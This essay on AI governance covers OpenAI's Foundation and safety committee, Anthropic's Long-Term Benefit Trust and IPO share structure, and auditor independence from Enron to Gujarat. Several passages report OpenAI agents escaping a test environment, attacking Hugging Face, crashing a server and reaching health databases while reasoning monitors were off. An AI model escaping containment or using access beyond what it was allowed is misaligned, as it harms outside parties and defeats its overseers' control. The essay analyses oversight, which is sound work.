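
The Foundation's stake was worth about $130 billion at the restructuring and about $167 billion at the end of 2025. In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, including the new money. If the Foundation still owned 26%, its stake would have been worth about $221.5 billion, but issuing new shares would have diluted it. If the whole $122 billion went into new shares, the older shares were worth $730 billion, and the Foundation's 26% of them was worth about $190 billion, or 22.3% of the company. Not For Private Gain gives both estimates and puts the stake at close to $200 billion.

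The Foundation's stake in OpenAI gives it a strong reason to protect the company. It planned to spend at least $1 billion on charitable work in the year after March 2026. A fall of just 1% in OpenAI's value would cost it about $1.9 billion on paper, nearly twice that amount. A director who cares about curing diseases, one of the Foundation's causes, could feel that halting a profitable model would take money away from patients.

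The Foundation also has reasons to hold the company back. Its mission covers everyone OpenAI's technology could hurt, whether or not they are customers. Most of its wealth is in OpenAI, so a disaster that ruined the company would also ruin the Foundation's finances, whereas a pension fund with shares in hundreds of companies could absorb the loss.

But these financial reasons are unlikely to balance out. Directors see the cost of a delay almost immediately, while nobody can point to the accident that a delay prevented. Much of the harm from a bad release would also fall on strangers, and it would lower OpenAI's share price only if they sued or customers left. So the stake probably tends to make the Foundation more cautious about disasters that could destroy OpenAI and more lenient about risks that other people would bear. The mission-only rule is supposed to keep these calculations out of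 safety decisions.

### The safety committee in 2026

The best evidence that the SSC has used its powers comes from the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Kolter testified in May 2026 that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee's requests for more data had also delayed other models, and that the company had not resisted. Not For Private Gain, which quotes the trial transcript, found this encouraging but could not find out when or why the committee had asked for the delays.

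Kolter's sworn testimony shows that the SSC does more than approve whatever management sends it. The lack of resistance may mean that the executives respect the committee, or that it has not yet asked them to give up much.

#### The Hugging Face attack

A harder test came in July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents, AI models that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The evaluator METR was among those who later investigated. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reported that OpenAI itself called the attack a "warning shot".

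OpenAI's staff had several chances to stop the tests. Not For Private Gain recounts that on 27 June they linked suspicious activity by agents to the evaluation, but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. The company patched the server and resumed its cyber evaluations three days later. The attack followed within a week. OpenAI has acknowledged that its system for monitoring the models' reasoning was not running on these evaluations.

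Continuing the tests was the kind of safety decision the MOU is meant to govern. There is no public account of whether anyone told the SSC about the earlier escapes or whether it took part in the decision to continue. OpenAI did announce that the SSC would oversee the investigation that followed.

The committee may not have known. Under the MOU, its chair has a right to whatever information the PBC's board receives, but that is of little use if executives don't recognise a problem or don't tell the board about it. To find out sooner, the committee would need its own people to read incident logs and question engineers.

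Not For Private Gain found no public evidence of staff dedicated to this work. The Foundation made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, and as of September it had no chief executive. Taylor testified at the Musk trial that the PBC was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization".

The shortage of staff would largely be the Foundation's own responsibility. The MOU obliges the PBC to provide the people and resources the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge, and the Foundation's board decides any disagreement about what is reasonable. The board could therefore probably get a team of investigators for the SSC if it wanted one, but nine of its members also run the company that would pay for the team.

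#### The pauses and the Astra models

In August OpenAI paused part of its training and testing after a preliminary finding that its next model, Astra, might have "critical" cyber capabilities, the highest level on the company's scale. On 18 August it announced that a significant number of Astra workloads would stay paused until they met stricter security requirements. It restarted its largest training run ten days later. OpenAI presented these pauses as company decisions, and Not For Private Gain does not credit the SSC with any of them.

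On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the critical level. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the policy that governs such decisions, did not yet specify safeguards for models at that level, although the company had promised to add them before any model reached it. OpenAI devised safeguards for Astra and promised to update the policy. The safeguards may have been good, but there was no agreed standard that the SSC could use to assess them or that outsiders could use to assess the SSC.

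OpenAI started rolling out the model that same week. The SSC has the final say on such releases, according to *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report. If so, the committee must have approved Astra or at least chosen not to stop it. Kolter had not commented publicly on the summer's incidents when the report came out, and OpenAI did not answer TechCrunch's question about his view of the company's approach to safety.

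Later in September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was shelving the planned October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal safety tests. One would hope for this from a working safety committee, but it is weak evidence that the SSC works, because executives can shelve a model without the committee, perhaps because they fear another scandal. Outsiders cannot tell who made the decision unless OpenAI says so.

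#### Late disclosure

OpenAI's agents also reached government databases that store sensitive health information, according to the California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), and OpenAI was late in disclosing its agents' access to a Medicare portal. The MOU does little to prevent such delays. Its 21-day notice rule applies only to corporate changes. For everything else, OpenAI must give Bonta's office "timely information about its operations" before their regular meetings, but the MOU sets no deadline for reporting an incident.

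The SSC has no duty under the MOU to publish its decisions either, so the public record doesn't show whether it pressed for an earlier disclosure or even knew about the access. The PBC must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. Not For Private Gain calls for that report to include what the committee knew about each incident and when it used its powers. This would do OpenAI little harm, since the report could leave out technical details that might help an attacker.

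### The first anniversary

A year after the deal, critics published the *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign website that grades the company on its promises. The *Report Card* judges that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent". It also says that Christiano's appointment came at the last minute and looked like a publicity move.

The site is a useful guide to the critics' case, but some of its judgements are harsher than its evidence supports. The MOU called for one more director without a PBC seat, and OpenAI appointed a well-known expert on AI risk weeks early. If two such directors out of eleven are too few, the attorneys general should have asked for more. The critics have a stronger case against the overlap between the two boards, which the agreement allowed and which gives most directors two conflicting jobs.

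EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic organisations, had already asked Bonta in May 2026 to revisit the agreement because of evidence from the Musk trial (Economic Security Project, *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition*, 2026). In September he opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack and subpoenaed OpenAI. He and Delaware's attorney general also joined a letter in which 25 attorneys general urged Congress to regulate frontier developers. They asked, among other things, for experienced leaders who could make critical safety decisions "unburdened by profit maximization". California and Delaware had tried to secure something very similar at OpenAI a year earlier.

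Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the OpenAI Foundation as a defendant alongside the PBC. It alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about this. Bonta blamed the attack on OpenAI's culture, which in his view puts growth and speed ahead of safety.

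His two claims rest on California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, which also apply to businesses that never signed an MOU. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state wants court orders to change OpenAI's conduct, surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 per violation against each defendant.

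OpenAI says it lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, though not all of these incidents were cyberattacks. If a court counted 80 of them as one violation each, the two defendants would owe $400,000 in total. A court could count violations differently and reach a far larger sum, but an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more. Any penalty against the Foundation would also come out of money meant for charity.

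OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and to its stronger safeguards, and said it would keep working with Bonta's office. Bonta's office complains that OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions about the incidents. Other developers' models did break into outside systems during tests in 2026, which supports part of Pusateri's reply. But his reply does not explain why OpenAI resumed its tests in July after the agents had crashed a server.

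No court has yet ruled on the allegations. If the case goes ahead, Bonta's lawyers may be able to obtain the SSC's minutes and question its members under oath. The public could then learn what the committee knew in June and July.

### The planned stock market listing

Lyn (2026) reported in *OpenAI being investigated by coalition of 42 US state attorneys general* that OpenAI filed confidential paperwork with the US Securities and Exchange Commission in June 2026 for a stock market listing. In August, its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told employees that OpenAI would be a public company in 2027 or sooner. A confidential filing lets a company start the regulator's review without publishing its accounts or committing to a listing date.

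A stock market listing would not necessarily weaken the Foundation's formal powers. New shareholders could vote on the PBC's directors only if the Foundation agreed to give them a vote. An amendment removing the Foundation's right to appoint those directors would also require its consent, after 21 days' notice to Bonta. Not For Private Gain asks OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers and the SSC's contract will remain in force after the listing.

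The pressure on the directors would still grow. OpenAI's value now changes mainly when it raises money or employees sell shares. Once the stock trades daily, halting a release could reduce the value of the Foundation's stake by billions of dollars within hours, and every employee with shares would see it happen. The SSC made its two known requests for a delay while OpenAI was private and could postpone a model without investors necessarily finding out.

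## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, but the buyers have little control over the company. Its seven founders hold just over half of the votes on most matters, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose five trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, elects directors to its board. The trust formally elects four of the seven directors, a majority, but it needs a committee's consent to fill the fourth seat.

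### Why Anthropic created the trust

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. That year they wrote a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" into the company's investment documents, and they spent the next two years revising the plan with corporate lawyers. Anthropic announced the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023.

Anthropic's announcement, *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, explains the reasoning behind the trust. Only stockholders can elect, remove or sue a company's directors, and many directors are paid partly in stock. The public cannot do any of these things, even if the company is a public benefit corporation (PBC). Customers can at least bargain with the company or leave, but a patient whose hospital is shut down in a cyberattack by a stolen model never had a contract with the model's developer.

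Anthropic's solution was to create "a different kind of stockholder" that would also hold directors to account for the public's interests. The LTBT is a purpose trust under Delaware law, so it serves a stated purpose rather than named beneficiaries. Its trustees must use their powers to ensure that Anthropic responsibly balances the three interests a PBC must weigh. The public benefit named in Anthropic's charter is the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

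Anthropic wanted the trustees to concentrate on rare, extreme risks and did not expect them to interfere in ordinary business. For example, it wanted them to make sure that executives had an incentive to test future models carefully for catastrophic dangers, even if a rival might launch first.

### Trustees and directors

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. One of them was Paul Christiano, who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in 2026. Under the 2023 rules, trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so executives cannot fill vacancies with friends, though the board did choose the trustees who picked everyone since. The short terms also make it easy for trustees to drop a colleague who has stopped attending or become a nuisance. Anthropic did not mention the trustees' pay in its announcement.

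Later trustees include Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, whom Anthropic presented as an expert in law, governance and international affairs, and Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's 2026 registration statement, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that the trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Trustees can ask experts for advice, but they first have to notice that they need it, and Christiano was the only AI safety researcher among the original five.

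The trust's share of the board grew in stages that depended on time and on how much money Anthropic had raised. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the trust was to elect one of five directors, then two, and eventually three. Anthropic promised that the trust would elect a majority within four years.

In May 2025 the trust appointed Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, to Anthropic's board (Advanced Television, *Netflix's Hastings appointed to Anthropic board*, 2025). The trust later appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Anthropic announced then that trust-appointed directors made up a majority of the board, ahead of the 2027 deadline.

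By the time of the listing, however, the board had seven seats. Three directors are a majority of five but not of seven, so whether the trust can elect a majority depends on the size of the board as well as the number of seats it can fill.

### Five classes of shares

Anthropic filed a confidential draft of its registration statement in June 2026 and published the document on 26 October. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* describes the five classes of common stock that the statement sets up.

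| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share, 49.9% of general votes in total | Yes |
| F | Founder LLC, the founders' company | 50.1% of general votes, from a single share | None |
| T | The LTBT | Elects and removes Class T directors, from a single share | None |
| N | Mainly business partners | None on general matters | Yes |
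| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | None |

(Anthropic's Class N has nothing to do with the Class N shares through which the OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI. Anthropic's are ordinary shares without the vote, and Google and Amazon hold some of them.)

Each founder still at Anthropic has one vote on how Founder LLC uses the Class F share. Decisions are made by majority, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, so four founders can currently direct 50.1% of the general votes. If only three founders remained, two could direct that share of the votes.

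Issuing more Class A shares does not reduce the founders' 50.1%. They also hold about 1.7 billion Class A shares between them, including some options and stock awards. That is roughly 9% of the company on a fully diluted basis, which counts shares that Anthropic has promised but not yet issued.

The Class F share is supposed to end about three years after fewer than three founders remain at the company, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). The board will then divide into three groups whose members serve three-year terms, so that only about a third of the seats come up for election each year. This would slow down an investor who wanted to take over the board after the founders had gone, as well as ordinary shareholders with a reasonable complaint.

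### When the trust has a majority

According to La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, the trust elects three of the seven board directors and other stockholders elect three more. The founders' 50.1% decides the stockholder elections. The trust also nominates the seventh director, but it can appoint or remove that person only with the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control.

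Suppose the trustees lose confidence in Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and one of its founders. The three directors chosen by the trust propose to replace him, and the three elected by the founders oppose it.

| Seventh seat | For replacing him | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filled by someone who agrees with the trust's directors | 4 | 3 | He goes |
| Filled by someone who agrees with the founders' directors | 3 | 4 | He stays |
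| Empty, because the committee rejects the trust's nominees | 3 | 3 | He stays |

The trust therefore has a working majority only if the seventh director agrees with it. An empty seat favours whoever wants to leave things as they are. With three votes against three, the trust's directors could not remove Dario Amodei, but they could block a merger or anything else that needed the board's approval. (These counts assume that everyone turns up. If the seventh seat were empty and one of the founders' directors missed the meeting, the trust's three would win by three votes to two under the usual rule that a majority of those present decides.)

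Whoever fills the seventh seat will be hard to remove. The trust cannot remove that director without the committee's agreement if she sides with the founders, and the founders apparently cannot remove her if she sides with the trust, because the power to remove Class T directors belongs to the trust. Both sides therefore have reason to be selective about who gets the seat, but the founders are under less pressure to fill it because their chief executive stays in place while it is empty.

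Winning the seventh vote could also help the trust win more than one decision. Boards usually choose their committees by majority vote, so unless Anthropic's charter fixes who sits on the nominating committee, four directors who agreed with the trust could replace the committee's members and keep the seat filled by someone who agreed with them from then on. The founders would know this when they considered the trust's nominee.

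Nasdaq, where Anthropic's shares trade, normally expects independent directors to handle nominations, but it exempts "controlled companies". According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic qualifies because the trust can elect a majority of its board, and it is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and Dario Amodei's sister, on the nominating committee. The trust's power to elect a majority therefore allows a founder to sit on the committee that can deny the trust that majority in practice.

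Anthropic does not make full use of the exemption. Financial Express reports that most of the company's directors are independent, as are all members of its audit and compensation committees.

### What the trustees can do and see

The trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. They would have to persuade the directors they elected to do it, or replace them with people who would, and then find a fourth vote. A director elected by the trust also has legal duties to the company and might disagree with the trustees.

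The trust's powers, as described, do not include a veto over releases like the one OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has. Anthropic's trustees would have to work through the board, and a model could be on sale for weeks before they had replaced any directors. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at UC Berkeley, told La Nación that the trust cannot determine the everyday decisions of directors or management. He said that trustees who disagree with the directors have to remove them, and "they may not be able to remove a majority".

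The trust's right to information also seems limited for a body meant to guard against catastrophes. In 2023 Anthropic gave it the right to be notified of certain actions that could significantly alter the company or its business. That would presumably cover a merger, but it might not cover a worrying test result or an attempted theft of a model. Anthropic mentioned no right for trustees to read incident logs or interview staff in private.

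Anthropic says the trustees advise its board and leaders. Advisers tend to learn about the company, but executives decide how much to tell them. OpenAI's old board had the same problem when it relied on Sam Altman for information about the company's safety reviews.

Directors are in a better position, because they can ask for company documents. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, whose members at the time of the October filing were Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former official in the Trump White House. Neither is a founder. Narasimhan should know what a proper safety case looks like, because he has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines in an industry where regulators can refuse a product.

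It is less clear that two part-time directors, neither known for technical work on AI, could tell whether Anthropic's engineers had missed something. They would need their own staff or an outside auditor who reported to them. For their committee to match OpenAI's, they would also need the power to delay a release.

### Overruling the trustees

Anthropic included "failsafe" provisions when it created the trust. A large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent, and the required majority would rise as the trust gained seats. Anthropic argued that the design was an experiment and that few people get such a design right the first time, so it wanted a way to repair mistakes that would become harder to use as the stakes rose.

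The provision worried people who had hoped the trust would restrain investors. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an early critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not published the details. Outsiders could not tell whether a few large investors could quickly form the required supermajority.

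Some form of override remains in the listed company. Mowshowitz concludes from the registration statement that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees vote through their Class E shares, which Anthropic allots almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. These shares will expire when the founders' Class F share does.

The new override seems to depend less on outside investors than the 2023 version did. This is an improvement if the danger is a hedge fund that wants faster releases, but it helps much less against the founders, because the trustees would be trying to restrain the people who hold one half of the override.

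The employees' half could be a real obstacle. Many employees joined Anthropic because of its stated concern for safety, and those with the most votes have promised to give away a lot of money. But OpenAI's staff turned against their board within days in 2023. Anthropic employees who had to choose between Dario Amodei and five trustees they had never met might quickly side with Amodei. They would also have less to donate if the fight hurt the share price.

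### The pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company intends to have in place as its models become more capable. Earlier versions included a pledge to pause development if the safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic dropped that pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported at the time that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

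A serious argument for the change is that if Anthropic stopped while equally capable rivals carried on, dangerous models would arrive at about the same time, and Anthropic would have less influence over how its rivals behaved. Anthropic made a similar point in 2023, when it argued that it needed to build frontier models and stay commercially viable to do useful safety research.

But a pledge to pause matters most when a company has a lot to lose by pausing. A company that is far ahead can stop for a month and lose very little. One with a rival close behind will be tempted to continue with weak safeguards, which the old pledge was meant to prevent. After the rewrite, Anthropic's commitment no longer covered this second situation, where the company was most likely to break it.

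This was a good test for the trust, because the decision concerned catastrophic risk and long-range policy, which Anthropic had said it created the trust to handle. The trustees had no known power to veto the rewrite, but they could give advice and replace the directors they had elected. Their 2023 right to notice covered actions that could significantly alter the company's business, and it is debatable whether a new safety policy counts as one.

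The new policy took effect, so the trustees either accepted it or objected and failed to stop it. If they accepted it after a proper debate, the trust may have worked as intended, since its purpose is to ensure a responsible balance and a trustee could sincerely believe that a pause by one company would achieve nothing. If they learned of it late or lost the argument, the trust was too weak to protect the company's best-known safety promise. To tell which happened, outsiders would need to know when the trustees saw the draft, what they advised and how the directors they had elected voted.

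A trust that publishes nothing gets little credit even when it does its job. Anthropic could fix this with little effort by publishing the trustees' opinion alongside any major change to the policy.

The company's more recent statements leave the position somewhat unclear. On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would pace its training and releases, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe", and would not bend to business or political pressure (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). But Mowshowitz reads the registration statement as saying that Anthropic will slow frontier development only if the rest of the industry does too.

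Both can be true if Anthropic holds back individual models it thinks are unsafe while refusing to fall behind in general. They conflict when it can keep up only by releasing a model it has doubts about. Dario Amodei's words would then seem to require a delay, but they are a chief executive's promise, and he is the person the trust would have to overrule.

### Protection from investors and from founders

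Anthropic's arrangements at least protect the company from outside investors, though critics sometimes write as though they were for show. Gadinis gave the example of Twitter, whose directors sold the company to Elon Musk in 2022. He said that even if the directors had thought Musk the wrong owner, his offer was so high that refusing it would have breached their duties to shareholders. Anthropic's directors could weigh other interests, and its founders could outvote shareholders who wanted to accept such an offer. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the structure could make an unwanted merger or tender offer more difficult, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*.

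Anthropic also makes a case for its founders, calling them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The seven have stayed together for more than five years in an industry where people quarrel and leave. At least four of them must agree on a decision, whereas Musk can decide alone at SpaceX. They have promised to give away 80% of their wealth. Their shares were worth about $165 billion at the end of the first day's trading, so they would still keep about $33 billion between them, but the promise weakens the charge that they are motivated by money.

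None of this helps if the founders are wrong. People who have built a company around the belief that they are the careful ones may find it hard to notice when they stop being careful. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told La Nación that Silicon Valley has "echo chambers" where people really believe their work is good for humanity. An outside check should be able to stop an honest founder with a blind spot, but the trust can do so only if it wins over a director whose appointment the founders can block.

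The OpenAI Foundation has the opposite weakness. It has ample legal power but little independence from OpenAI. Anthropic's trustees own no stock and lose nothing when they slow the company down. A trust with their independence and the Foundation's powers would be a much stronger check than either company has.

Anthropic has sometimes stressed how little the trust could disrupt the company. After OpenAI's board fired Altman in 2023, worried investors and clients asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same could happen at Anthropic. He told them it could not, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*. That was a sensible answer for investors, but a member of the public might have preferred to hear that the board could remove the chief executive if necessary and that the company would survive.

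Even with four votes, the trust's directors would need the staff to stay, as OpenAI's old board discovered. Amazon and Google have no general vote through their Class N shares, but Anthropic depends on both for computing power, much as OpenAI depended on Microsoft. The Los Angeles Times could not find a clear answer in the prospectus to what would happen if the trustees decided that the founders were no longer committed to safety and the board's majority tried to act on that judgment.

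### The share offering

Investors did not seem to mind the lack of control. Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising $81.3 billion in the largest initial public offering on record. A private sale raised another $26 billion. Investors ordered about six times as many shares as were available, and the stock closed its first day, 19 November, at $97.17, according to The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026). That price valued the company at about $1.27 trillion on the shares then outstanding, or $1.75 trillion fully diluted.

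The demand for shares is weak evidence about the trust, since people had many reasons to want them. Anthropic's revenue, for example, reached $17 billion in the third quarter, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*. Still, buyers who expected the trustees to block profitable models would presumably have offered less. The prospectus had warned them that Anthropic's public benefit purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities.

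The money makes a pause easier to afford, as Dario Amodei suggested when he said the listing had strengthened the company's finances. But Anthropic has promised to buy roughly $500 billion of chips and data-centre capacity, by the Los Angeles Times' count, and it cannot cancel most of these deals. If it held back a model for six months, it would lose the sales and still have to pay for the computers.

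The listing also made thousands of employees millionaires. Rules that stop early holders from selling will expire in stages around the company's first earnings reports, and the research firm PitchBook expects 2027 to be the weakest year in its forecast for the stock. An employee waiting to sell would have a strong financial reason to oppose a delay that month.

Outsiders should at least learn more than they did before. Gadinis expects Anthropic to disclose a good deal in response to investors' questions, partly because it will want their trust. US securities rules also require a listed company to announce a director's departure within days and, if the director resigned over a disagreement, to describe it. The trustees are not directors, so if one resigned in protest, the public might hear about it only from that trustee.

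## Who pays the auditor: Arthur Andersen and an experiment in Gujarat

Most companies choose and pay their own auditors. This arrangement, called "auditee pays", gives an auditor a reason to keep the client happy. Proposals for AI audits illustrate the danger with the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which approved the accounts of Enron, an energy company that went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding debts and losses from investors. For a possible remedy, they cite a trial that economists ran in the Indian state of Gujarat, in which some factories could no longer choose or pay their pollution auditors.

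Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors who compete for a developer's contracts may end up "rubber stamping" its claims. They want an oversight body for AI auditors, similar to the one Congress created for accounting firms after Enron.

### Andersen's two jobs at Enron

In 2000 Andersen earned about $25 million from Enron for auditing its accounts and about $27 million for consulting and other work. Enron used partnerships run by its finance chief to keep losses out of its accounts. Andersen's staff advised on some of these deals and then audited the results. In November 2001 Enron corrected its accounts, cutting the profits it had reported since 1997 by nearly $600 million.

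The consulting work affected Andersen's judgement in two ways. An auditor who objected to one of the partnerships might be criticising advice that Andersen had sold. Enron could also punish a strict auditor by cancelling a consulting contract, which few investors would notice, whereas they would ask questions if it dismissed the auditor.

Andersen's partners knew that Enron's accounting was aggressive. In February 2001 a group of them discussed whether to keep Enron as a client and decided to do so. An internal email about the meeting mentioned that fees could reach $100 million a year. Carl Bass, an accounting specialist at Andersen's headquarters, had objected to some of Enron's methods. Enron complained about him, and within weeks Andersen took him off its work for Enron.

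Andersen as a whole could have afforded to lose Enron. The $52 million it received from Enron was less than 0.6% of its worldwide revenue of about $9.3 billion. But the partner in charge of the audit had built his career on Enron, and he had far more to lose than the firm did. A limit on the share of an auditor's income that could come from one client would therefore have done little here, unless it applied to individual partners.

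Andersen's staff destroyed Enron documents as investigators closed in. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002, and it stopped auditing public companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because of faulty jury instructions, but by then little of the firm remained. The risk of losing everything did not make Andersen more careful, which is a problem for the view that auditors can be trusted to protect their reputations. One likely reason is that the risk was remote and shared by all the partners, while the fees were certain and credited to the Houston office.

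Payment was probably not the only reason Andersen's audits failed. Enron's executives hid some facts from Andersen, and a completely independent auditor might have missed those too. But Bass did notice a problem, and Andersen responded by removing him.

### What the Sarbanes–Oxley Act changed

In July 2002, Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which bars accounting firms from doing most kinds of consulting for public companies they audit, such as designing a client's financial software or running its internal audits. Firms can still give tax advice if the client's audit committee approves.

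Under the Act, every director on the audit committee must be independent of management. The committee hires the auditor, sets the fee and settles disputes between the auditor and the executives. Before the Act, the finance executives whose work the auditor was checking often had most of the influence over these decisions. The Act also requires the partner who leads an audit to hand over to someone else after five years.

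The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit that sets auditing standards, inspects accounting firms and can fine or ban them. National Law Review's *What Directors Should be Asking About the Audit and the Auditors Now* describes it as "the auditor of the auditors". Its inspectors examine individual audits in detail, as well as how a firm trains and pays its partners. Listed companies and brokers fund the PCAOB through a compulsory fee, so an accounting firm cannot threaten to withhold its funding.

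Congress let companies keep paying their own auditors and replacing them, though independent directors now make the decision. Three former chairs of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets, testified in favour of making companies change auditors periodically (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013, *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*). Congress did not adopt the idea.

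### How often audits are deficient

The PCAOB counts an audit as deficient if the firm signed its opinion without enough appropriate evidence to support it. Suppose a company claims that its unsold goods are worth $50 million, and the auditor accepts this without testing the estimate. The audit is deficient even if the goods really are worth $50 million. The Center for Audit Quality, the audit industry's own body, stresses in its guide *PCAOB Inspection Reports* that a deficiency does not necessarily mean the accounts were wrong.

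The latest inspection results for the six largest US audit firms came out on 13 August 2026. The table shows the share of inspected audits that were deficient, as reported in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026).

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
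| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| These "Big Four" combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

Smaller firms tend to do worse than the Big Four. Inspectors found problems in 39% of the audits they examined in 2024 and in about half of those at eight mid-sized firms, according to Bloomberg Law's *Mid-tier Auditors Struggle to Shed High Error Rates in US Exams* (2025). These figures probably overstate how often ordinary audits go wrong, because inspectors mostly pick audits they consider risky.

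The Big Four's sudden improvement in 2025 is hard to interpret. The number of deficient audits fell from about 50 to about 20, with around 255 inspected each year, which is too large a drop to be luck. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) notes that the earlier trend would have led to a deficiency rate of 14% to 17%, and suggests that the PCAOB may have become more lenient. The SEC had recently replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. Accounting firms can also challenge draft findings in private, and the board can then change them.

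The blog's author concedes that this is speculation, since the law keeps the process confidential. PCAOB staff have since reported improvement across a broad range of firms in the 2025 inspections, according to Bramwell's *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says* (2026). But both sets of results come from the PCAOB, so the staff report cannot settle whether the PCAOB's standards slipped. Other evidence partly supports the doubts. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026) reports that penalties against auditors fell by half in 2025, to about $17.6 million. Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* reports that findings rose slightly that year in an international survey of audit regulators.

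If AI auditors get a similar overseer, the deficiency rates it publishes could fall because audits improved or because politicians pressured its inspectors, and outsiders would have trouble telling which.

### The expectations gap

A financial auditor promises "reasonable assurance" that a company's accounts contain no material misstatement, whether from error or fraud. A misstatement is material if it could change an investor's decision. Reasonable assurance is a high degree of confidence but not certainty, because auditors test samples and determined executives can forge records. Many people take a clean audit to mean that a company is honest and in good health, which is more than the auditor promises. Accountants call this difference the expectations gap.

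A badly run company can therefore get a clean opinion by reporting its losses accurately, though the auditor must warn readers if there is substantial doubt that the company will survive the next year. Auditors sometimes use the expectations gap to excuse poor work, but it does not excuse Andersen, because Enron's accounts were materially wrong and it was Andersen's job to find that out.

The gap could be wider for AI. A customer who reads that outsiders have audited a developer's safety may conclude that its models are safe, when the auditor may have established only that the company followed its own safety policy, which could be weak. An AI audit's findings also go out of date faster. A company's accounts for 2025 do not change after the year ends, but a developer can alter a model the week after an audit. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding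 and that the finding lapse automatically when any of those assumptions no longer holds.

### How pollution audits worked in Gujarat

Since 1996, certain factories in Gujarat have had to submit a pollution audit every year. Each factory hires a private firm, whose staff visit for about a day in each of three seasons to take samples of air and waste water. The firm sends a report to the factory and to the state regulator, which can shut down a factory that pollutes too much.

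An audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could revoke its licence for a false report. Despite these safeguards, regulators, auditors and factories all told Duflo and colleagues that the reports were unreliable. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, roughly $500 at the time. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the trial, cost about 40,000 rupees to carry out, and some auditors were evidently inventing readings.

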